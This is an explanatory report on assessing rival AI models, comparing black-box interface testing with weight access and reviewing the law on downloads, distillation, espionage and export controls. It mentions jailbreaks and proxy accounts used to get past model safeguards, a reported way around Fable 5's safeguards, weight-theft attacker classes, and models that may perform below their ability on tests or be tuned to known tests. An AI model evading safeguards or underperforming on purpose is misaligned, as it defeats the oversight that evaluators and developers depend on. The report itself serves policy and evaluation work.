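# Assessing a rival's AI capabilities: access to its models compared with black-box evaluation

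## The question, and the levels of access to a model

Governments and AI companies test foreign competitors' models to find out how capable those competitors are. How much they learn depends on their access. Some models are available only through a website or paid service, where an assessor can send questions and score the answers. Others are files that anyone can download, so an assessor can run the model on private machines, retrain it and examine its internal calculations. For an unreleased model, the assessor must rely on the developer's statements and indirect evidence.

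Most of the public evidence concerns American and British assessments of Chinese models. Chinese companies lead in downloadable models, while the strongest American models are available only as services. American assessors can therefore often examine Chinese models more closely than Chinese assessors can examine American ones.

### Models, weights and interfaces

A large language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The developer's training process sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this computation. The model is the function p_θ(y | x), where θ is the weights, x is the text so far and y is a candidate next token. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026,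 has 2.8 trillion weights. The weight files Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, and can also change it.

Most users reach a model through an interface (API), which takes inputs and returns outputs while the provider keeps the weights. A closed model is available only this way, through its developer or a licensed host. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data private, or attach conditions to commercial use, as Moonshot did with K3.

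A model's test score depends on how the tester runs the model, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the time allowed for reasoning, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model use tools and work in many steps. Elicitation means varying these things, and sometimes retraining the model, to get it to show the most it can do. Moonshot AI warned in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's output may become highly unstable if a scaffold fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. An outsider with unsuitable software could thus get a poor result from a strong model. A low score alone does not show whether the model or the elicitation was weak.

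### Three things an assessor may want to know

"How good is the rival's AI?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

An assessor may want to know the most the model can do. This matters when preparing for a determined attacker, who will remove obstacles and try many times. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 and compared it with models including American closed ones. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and reach maximal capability, as they explained in their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public versions of those models run with the safeguards on, so the scores are for a configuration that an ordinary customer cannot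 buy.

A deployed service can perform differently from the model it runs on, because it also includes filters, standing instructions, usage limits and sometimes a rule that sends certain requests elsewhere. Moonshot AI encountered this difference when it tested American models against K3. On one set of long programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" in 35% of cases; a fallback generally means a switch to another model. Moonshot conceded that this may have lowered Fable 5's measured performance. On one of Moonshot's own benchmarks, 10% of tasks triggered the cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A score that includes such interruptions is the right one for a company choosing a product, but it is probably too low for a state that wants to know what Anthropic's model could do in the hands of Anthropic or an American agency.

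The broadest question is what the rival as a whole can do, including with models it has not released. *GLM-5.3* (2026), published in the AI newsletter Interconnects on the day that Z.ai, another Beijing developer, announced the model of that name, questions whether American developers are struggling to pull ahead as much as they appear to be. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and the article considers it "very, very likely" that the two American companies have far better models internally. If so, comparing released models makes the Chinese developers look closer to the American ones than they are. This is an informed outsider's judgement, not a measurement, but any rival's released models show only the minimum it can do.

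Even the lower bound on a rival's capabilities is open to dispute, because its model can owe part of its ability to another developer's. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The usual technique is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. According to Interconnects, distillation is a minor factor in GLM-5.3's case. Z.ai attributed the model's gains to more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power, and the infrastructure for that kind of training is hard to copy from another model's answers. The two accounts differ over what Z.ai could achieve if it lost access to American models. Testing GLM-5.3 cannot settle this, because its benchmark results would look the same on either account.

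### Levels of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the assessor designs inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers everything inside the model: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an answer) and the gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. It also lets the assessor fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and deployed the system, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

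The table arranges these ideas as a rival's assessor would meet them.

| Level of access | What the assessor can observe | What the assessor can change | Who controls the running conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published claims only | The developer's scores, descriptions and demonstrations | Nothing | The developer, who also chose the tests |
| Interface | Outputs for chosen inputs; speed, price and refusals | Prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts, and any settings on offer | The provider, who can filter, limit, update or withdraw the service |
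| Interface with token probabilities or retraining | The above, plus how likely the model was to produce particular tokens | The above, plus the model's behaviour, by fine-tuning on the provider's terms | The provider, who can refuse training examples and keeps the retrained model |
| Weights | Outputs, all token probabilities, activations and gradients | Everything in the model, including its trained refusals | The assessor, within the limits of the available hardware |
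| Weights with training data, code and staff | All of the above, plus how the developer made the model and what it tried | All of the above, plus the training process itself, with enough computing power | The assessor for the model; the rival for the completeness of the records and the candour of the staff |

In the notation above, an ordinary interface gives samples drawn from p_θ, a richer interface gives some of the values of p_θ, and a download gives θ. Suppose that a model would produce a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An assessor with a plain interface should expect to wait about 10,000 tries to see it once. An assessor who can read token probabilities can take the answer y = (y₁, …, yₙ), feed it to the model one token at a time after the question x, and multiply:

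P(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

One pass through the text gives the figure. The method is limited because many services reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and because the formula applies to one exact string, while many different programs might break into the same computer. Still, it shows how a modest amount of internal information can replace many queries.

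An assessor who has the weights no longer has to guess which questions to ask. Gradients let a program search for inputs that produce a chosen behaviour, and fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but does not normally display. Casper and colleagues make both points, and add that a black-box assessor sees outputs only after any filters have acted on them, and so cannot study the filters and the model separately. When a rival's service declines to write an attack program, the assessor may not be able to tell whether the model could not write it, refused to, or wrote it and had its answer blocked. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

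Their argument concerns audits, in which a developer lets outsiders look for faults in its product. A rival's assessor often has a simpler aim, such as deciding which of two models solves more programming problems, and the models' outputs may be enough for that. The case for deeper access is stronger when the assessor wants to know what someone else could do with a model, or whether it might have performed below its ability on a test.

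The levels do not form a strict order. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, information from outside the box is a separate category, and an assessor can have plenty of it without being able to run the model. A developer's technical report is a limited form of it, as is a published claim, the lowest level in the table. For example, before anyone outside Moonshot had K3's weights, the company had announced that the model activates 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, known as experts, at a time. An outsider would struggle to establish this by asking the model questions. Retraining is also hard to place in the scheme. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or something very close to it, but a provider can fine-tune a model on a customer's examples and keep the weights. The customer's access is then better described as grey-box.

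### Who runs the model, and how deeply anyone examines it

The table covers both who runs the model and how deeply the assessor examines it, two questions that are often treated as one. Having the weights makes a deep examination possible, but many assessors who could download a model only prompt it.

CAISI's first large study of Chinese models, in September 2025, is an example. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports how many tasks the models solved, what they cost to use, how often they obeyed malicious instructions and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek had published the weights, so CAISI could have retrained the models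 or inspected their internals. But apart from the figures on cost and downloads, every finding in the summary comes from the models' outputs, so the method is black-box evaluation regardless of who owned the computers the models ran on.

The reverse combination is also possible. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model, including gradient calculations and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its weights. The auditor can examine the model almost as thoroughly as on their own machines. Rivals would have to agree to this arrangement, and the assessor would need a way to check that the model provided was the real one.

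The operator can also be a third party, neither the developer nor the assessor. On the day K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model interfaces. An assessor who rents K3 from one of these hosts avoids depending on Moonshot but still does not control the machine. Moonshot also relied on a third party to run Claude Fable 5, an American model, in a test of low-level programming for graphics chips, and cautioned that the results might include fallbacks.

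A reader of any published assessment therefore needs to know both where the model was run and whether the assessor examined its internals. An assessor that runs a model on its own machines avoids the provider's filters and silent updates, but learns nothing about the model's internals unless it also examines them. The House Homeland Security Committee raised a related concern in one of its findings, that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Downloading a model does not solve that problem if the assessor then runs only ordinary evaluations.

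An assessor can learn more about what a model can do from its weights than from the developer's own service, but less about what the developer's customers get. Z.ai, for example, checks requests to its service with a classifier, a small program that sorts them by risk, and monitors the model's written reasoning. Neither safeguard comes with the download, so a copy of GLM-5.3 on a government server would run without them.

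### How access changes with time

The same model can move from one row of the table to another within days. Moonshot AI announced K3 as "available today" on its website, in its applications and through its interface, and promised the full weights by 27 July 2026. The British and American evaluators give the release date as 16 July, and Moonshot's notes to the announcement date some of the scores to the same day. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that day that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. A countdown on Moonshot's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Upcoming release* (2026), also showed 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported on 28 July that the company had published the weights the day before, with a detailed technical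 report.

For eleven days, outsiders could use K3 only as a service. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* dates the launch to 17 July and reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint assessment during this period, on 23 July. They had run only a selection of their cyber tests because of what they called the specifics of K3's hosting setup, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. Four days later, anyone with the hardware could have run the full set without Moonshot's permission, though Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

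GLM-5.3 followed a similar course for a different reason. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company had found the model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights.

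Access during the delay came in tiers. Selected security partners could evaluate the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for them. On the day of the announcement, Interconnects found GLM-5.3 available only to subscribers of Z.ai's coding plan, with the interface to follow. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, also from before the weights came out, lists the interface as well. Z.ai's release log, *New Released* (2026), dates GLM-5.3 to 18 August, four days after the announcement, which may be when general access began. The weights are now on Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face. In those two weeks, "interface access" gave security partners exploit features that subscribers lacked, so a subscriber's test could have understated the model's ability in cybersecurity, the field that worried its developer.

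A developer cannot recall model weights once others have downloaded them. Z.ai acknowledged that once GLM-5.3 was public, it could not control how people modified or used it. An assessor can keep an unchanged copy of such a model and repeat earlier tests on it. With a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders can test only through the provider's interface for as long as the provider keeps the weights to itself. The provider can alter or retire that service at any time, so a later assessor may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

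### Who assesses whom

In the United States the public work falls mainly to CAISI. Its mandate to study Chinese models comes from the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which tells the Department of Commerce, acting through CAISI, to research frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of them. The clause, quoted in full by the law firm Steptoe in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, concerns only the models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI also has wider authority. The plan calls for it to carry out national security evaluations with the security agencies and research institutions. Another law firm's summary, Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists a joint task with the Department of Energy and the National Security Council to assess foreign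 frontier AI projects. NIST describes CAISI's duties as including the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

CAISI has an interest in the results of its evaluations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the DeepSeek study by saying "American AI dominates" and credited his department with securing continued American leadership. When CAISI later judged that the gap with China was widening, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the agency probably has a political agenda and compared its result with an independent index that showed a roughly constant gap. This does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to tests that outsiders can repeat, and open weights make this easier.

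CAISI has better access to American models than to Chinese ones. Under agreements with developers, it can test models before release, and the developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It normally starts testing a Chinese model only when the model is released to the public.

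The United Kingdom's AISI also tests Chinese open-weight models, with an emphasis on cyber attack. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, drawing on a Financial Times report, describes the institute's July 2026 study, which covered both single tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, and longer attacks that the models carried out on their own. The institute was partly concerned with defence, because attackers with a capable downloadable model might find and exploit software flaws before the software's owners could repair them.

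Intelligence agencies publish much less. The CAISI agreements allow for testing in classified settings and for evaluators from across the government, and the House Homeland Security Committee attached a classified annex to its report. The public record is therefore partial, and outsiders cannot tell whether the secret assessments involve deeper access to the models or only draw on other kinds of evidence.

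In the other direction, the clearest published examples come from Chinese companies, not state institutes. Z.ai's table of results for GLM-5.3 includes Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 "w/ fallback" and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot compared K3 with the same American models. Both companies took some of the American figures from public leaderboards or other organisations' tests. Where Moonshot ran the American models itself, it tested them with the fallbacks and guards in place, which CAISI can have switched off by arrangement with the developers.

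## What the law forbids, permits and can compel

An assessor can download a rival's model, use it as a customer or take it covertly, and a regulator can sometimes order the developer to give access. Different laws govern each route. Downloads and customer access both became less dependable in 2026, when the American and Chinese governments began to treat advanced models as exports that may need the state's permission.

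### Downloading the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights attaches a licence that lets anyone use them on stated conditions. The MIT licence, one of the most permissive, allows copying, modification and sale as long as the copyright notice stays with the copies. DeepSeek released R1 under this licence in January 2025, so a foreign government may run the model, retrain it and publish what it finds.

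Moonshot AI has since tightened its licence terms. It released its K2 model in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which Willison quotes. Any company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The Kimi K3 License drops the MIT name and requires large businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee sees such clauses as a sign that Chinese developers, having won users with free models, are starting to charge for them.

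Neither condition seems to apply to a government laboratory that tests K3 on its own machines, since the laboratory sells nothing. Moonshot AI also lists research first among the uses for which it released the weights. The conditions matter more to an assessor who rents K3, because the largest hosting companies now need Moonshot's agreement to offer it.

A host can also add restrictions that do not come with the downloaded model. Databricks, an American data company that offers Moonshot's models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" a competing product. A government agency that only records scores would not break this rule, but an American AI developer might if it used its test results to improve its own model.

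Z.ai, which the House committee calls Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms need a licence to supply it with controlled goods or technology. The listing does not stop them from downloading what Z.ai has published.

Bans on government devices affect assessors more directly, but they usually allow testing. The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Department of Defense to exclude AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from its systems, but allows waivers for purposes including research, testing and evaluation. A House bill of February 2025, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, would apply across federal agencies. It has the same exceptions as the 2022 law against TikTok, for law enforcement, national security activities and security researchers. Official evaluators can therefore still study these models, though probably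 on separate machines and with paperwork.

### Using the model as a customer

Anyone who tests a closed model through its interface has accepted a contract. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models, reverse engineering the service, and bypassing its limits or protective measures. Testing a model on mathematics problems stays within such terms. Trying to get past its refusals may breach them, even though an assessor has good reason to do so when measuring the most the model can do. Additional agreements may also apply. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), for example, particular parts of the service can have their own.

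American developers also refuse customers by location. OpenAI began blocking access to its interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to any company more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries. Moonshot nevertheless published results for Claude Fable 5, some from its own tests. In its notes, it described the software it used to run the model, but not the account or country it connected through.

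Breaking a contract is not usually a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access (18 U.S.C. 1030). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. A paying customer who ignores a clause against competitive use is therefore unlikely to violate the Act, although the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. A customer who has been blocked by the provider and then opens accounts under false names faces a greater legal risk. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, but the policy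 binds only the department and does not prevent civil suits.

Subsection (f) of the Act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) could rely on this exception, but CAISI, as part of a standards institute, is neither kind of agency. The exception gives no protection under foreign law. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law punishes intrusion into computer systems and the taking of data from them, regardless of who ordered them.

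### The distillation advisory and honest testing

Large-scale querying has looked more suspicious since the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar accusation in April. He wrote to agency heads that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to get past the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

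Beijing rejected the September accusations as unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, called them "still contested allegations". She also pointed out that the agencies had alleged unauthorized access to restricted capabilities, which is a narrower charge than distillation.

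The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. Toner (2026) made the same point to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics often distil commercial models for research. An advisory has no legal force, so it neither makes mass querying an offence nor creates an exemption for evaluators. It is likely to affect honest testers by giving providers a stronger reason to watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

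The number of exchanges is a poor way to tell the two groups apart. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary evaluation can easily exceed. Moonshot's published tests include a set of 500 tasks with a limit of 100 turns each, so a single run on one model could require 50,000 exchanges. A tester who repeats every task several times to see how often the model succeeds needs even more.

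The content of their queries can also look alike. Evaluators and distillers both send hard problems in bulk, often about programming, and want long worked answers. A provider cannot observe whether the customer then scores the answers or trains on them. It can see who opened the account, whether the customer disguised its location, and whether the customer asked permission, so an honest tester does best to register openly and agree the volume in advance.

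This advice suits an academic better than a rival. A developer that knows who is testing its model can treat that customer differently, and an assessor who suspects this may prefer to pose as an ordinary user. But false identities are a main part of the conduct that American officials condemn, and a covert evaluation would look much like a distillation campaign to the provider. Even an open evaluation leaves the tester with successful answers that would make good training data. A government that passed those answers to its own AI companies would be doing what the advisory describes.

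### Covert acquisition

American intelligence agencies have broad authority to study foreign AI. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, defines foreign intelligence to include information on the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations and persons. Information about a foreign company's unreleased model fits this definition. The order is only a general framework, and particular methods need further authority, especially when they affect Americans.

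Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 adds limits for signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Its twelve legitimate objectives include assessing the capabilities of foreign governments and entities they control. Another objective covers foreign organizations that may threaten national security. Applying the first to a private company such as Moonshot would require evidence of state control, while the second might apply if the company's models could help attackers.

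The order also prohibits collecting foreign commercial secrets "to afford a competitive advantage" to American companies, and permits collecting them only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. The NSA could therefore seek a Chinese developer's weights to judge whether the model can break into power stations, but not to help OpenAI build a better product. This distinction is harder to maintain once the agency has the information, because a description of how a rival achieved some result would be valuable to both the security services and industry.

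China has publicly accepted a similar principle. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover theft for national security, so each side could keep spying for that purpose. The two have accused each other of hacking ever since.

American law restricts private assessors more than government agencies. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, with up to 15 years in prison if the theft is for the benefit of a foreign government and up to ten if it is for commercial gain (18 U.S.C. 1831–1832). The Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies. It applies abroad when the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or when part of the offence takes place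 in the United States. An American developer could therefore be prosecuted at home for stealing an unreleased model in Beijing. The Act does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, so it allows assessors to study a model they downloaded lawfully. Weights that anyone can download are also no longer secret.

Lawyers have long disputed whether international law forbids peacetime espionage. No general treaty bans it, and almost every state practises it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a legal experts' study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage by states is not unlawful in itself, though the methods used may be. Many lawyers think agents breach a state's sovereignty if they damage a computer on its territory or enter that territory to copy files. France treats unauthorized penetration of its systems as a possible breach, but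 the British government said in 2018 that it did not regard sovereignty as a separate rule against cyber operations. It is unclear whether covertly copying a weights file breaches sovereignty, because states disagree about the rule and the copying leaves the original unharmed.

Domestic law is much clearer for the people who carry out the theft. China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", as well as state secrets. That wording could cover an employee who gave internal test results to a foreign government. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the transfer of "important data" abroad, sets tighter rules for "core data", and allows China to pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms its security. It also forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without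 permission. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 authorizes China's own intelligence agencies to use "necessary" means at home and abroad.

The best-known public estimate of the resources needed to steal a model's weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. The fourth is roughly comparable to 100 skilled people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million and the support of a state. The fifth, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The classes are definitions for planning defences, not estimates of what it would cost to steal a particular model, and a careless developer might lose its weights to a much weaker attacker. The report concluded that no developer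 could yet protect its weights against the fifth class and that doing so would probably need help from national security agencies.

That judgement is now more than two years old, and developers have since strengthened their security. But Anthropic designed the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 against criminals, corporate spies and other non-state groups, not against states that targeted the company specifically. Espionage by a leading state thus remained a realistic possibility, but it would cost more than any assessor would pay for a model that anyone can download.

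### Compelled access in the European Union

The European Union can legally obtain deeper access. Its AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 91, the Commission can require these companies to hand over the technical documentation the Act makes them keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

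Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do so when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, which are risks from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. The Commission can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Running a trained model requires its weights as well as source code. "Further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover supervised access to the weights, but no court has ruled on it. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

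The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about twice that. The power therefore applies to leading Chinese models as well as American ones, if their developers offer them in Europe.

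The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. There is no public sign that it had used Article 92 to evaluate a model by December. It may have requested documents, since it need not announce such requests. Article 92 would be poorly suited to assessing a rival's capabilities. The Commission must tie each evaluation to compliance or systemic risk, it owes the provider confidentiality, and a developer that objects strongly enough can withdraw from the European market. Neither the United States nor China could use the power to gain access to the other's models.

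### American restrictions on access to Claude

For 18 days in June 2026, American export law blocked access to two American models, even through their ordinary interface. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had withheld from wide release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, included "deemed" exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

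Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order extended to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. As the order was worded, a British evaluator needed a licence just as a Chinese one did.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department made two new claims: that it has authority over a model itself, and that providing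 access to a model is an export. Export control specialists quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) doubted the second claim, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. If they are right, American export law can stop Anthropic from sending its models' weights to China but cannot stop it from letting people there query the models remotely.

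No court settled the matter. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the method found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

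The June order is no longer in force in December 2026, though the same legal theory could be used again. After the order was withdrawn, foreign assessors no longer needed an export licence for Mythos, but in early July they still had no lawful way to use it because only some trusted American organisations had access.

### Chinese restrictions on models and weights

Beijing was considering its own restrictions at the same time. Officials led by the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight and unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported this on 8 July, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks. One of them said officials had also discussed treating the theft or leaking of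 AI technology as an offence under the national security law. Two described Chinese fears that Washington might use Mythos against China.

The talks preceded a formal proposal. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A restricted technology needs a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, an analysis by a Beijing law firm of the revision to the catalogue, explains that a model's weights, source code and architecture would become restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

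- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights in this context;
- its capability is at a leading level worldwide.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold as of 20 October. Four had crossed the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third and vaguest condition is a place in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft does not specify which ranking counts, so a model could need a licence because it scored well on a foreign evaluator's test.

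Other entries in the draft cover models according to their training data and use. The draft would prohibit the export of a model trained on "core data" and offered as a service, and would require a licence for one trained on "important data", with an exception for small amounts under several conditions. It would also restrict AI tools that exceed a certain standard at finding software vulnerabilities, the ability that British and American evaluators have tested most closely in Chinese models.

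How far this would shut out a foreign assessor depends on the form of access. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain is exempt, and that using a restricted model through an interface or app is not an export but running one on infrastructure abroad is. The ministry has promised automatic authorization for some cases, including open-source technology, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that servers abroad owned by the Chinese provider could also qualify. The table shows the result for a model in the restricted category.

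| Form of access | Under the October draft | Registration duty since 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface or app | Outside the controls | Appears not to apply |
| Weights already published | Exempt | Appears not to apply |
| First publication of new weights | Unclear; automatic authorization may be available | Unclear |
| Model running on servers abroad | Licence needed; automatic authorization possible for the provider's own servers | Applies if the developer licenses the technology to a foreign host |
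| Private licence for the weights | Licence needed | Applies |

How the rules treat first publication matters most to outside evaluators. An exemption covers technology that is already public, but it does not clearly cover making technology public for the first time. The form that exporters must now complete includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk also thinks developers have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final.

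Only the registration duty is in force. Companies must register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology, and must also register exports that were under way on 16 October. Registration lets the state collect information and does not mean that a licence is required, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress. The promised exemptions and automatic licences have no settled legal effect until the final catalogue appears.

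The public comment period closed on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, still describes the catalogue as a draft whose final scope is undecided. Foreign assessors can keep using their copies of K3 and GLM-5.3 whatever Beijing decides. Later, larger models may be harder to obtain. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the size at which the draft would require a licence.

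## Testing a rival's model through its public interface

An assessor who cannot download a model has to test it through a service that someone else runs. Outsiders had to test Kimi K3 this way for the eleven days before Moonshot AI published the weights, and Chinese assessors are permanently limited to this method with the leading American models. Sending tasks and scoring the answers is fairly simple, but it is harder to know what produced the answers and how much to conclude from a few dozen of them.

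### The procedure

UK AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is a useful public example of black-box evaluation. It covered open-weight models but judged them only by their outputs, so a tester could follow the same steps with a closed model.

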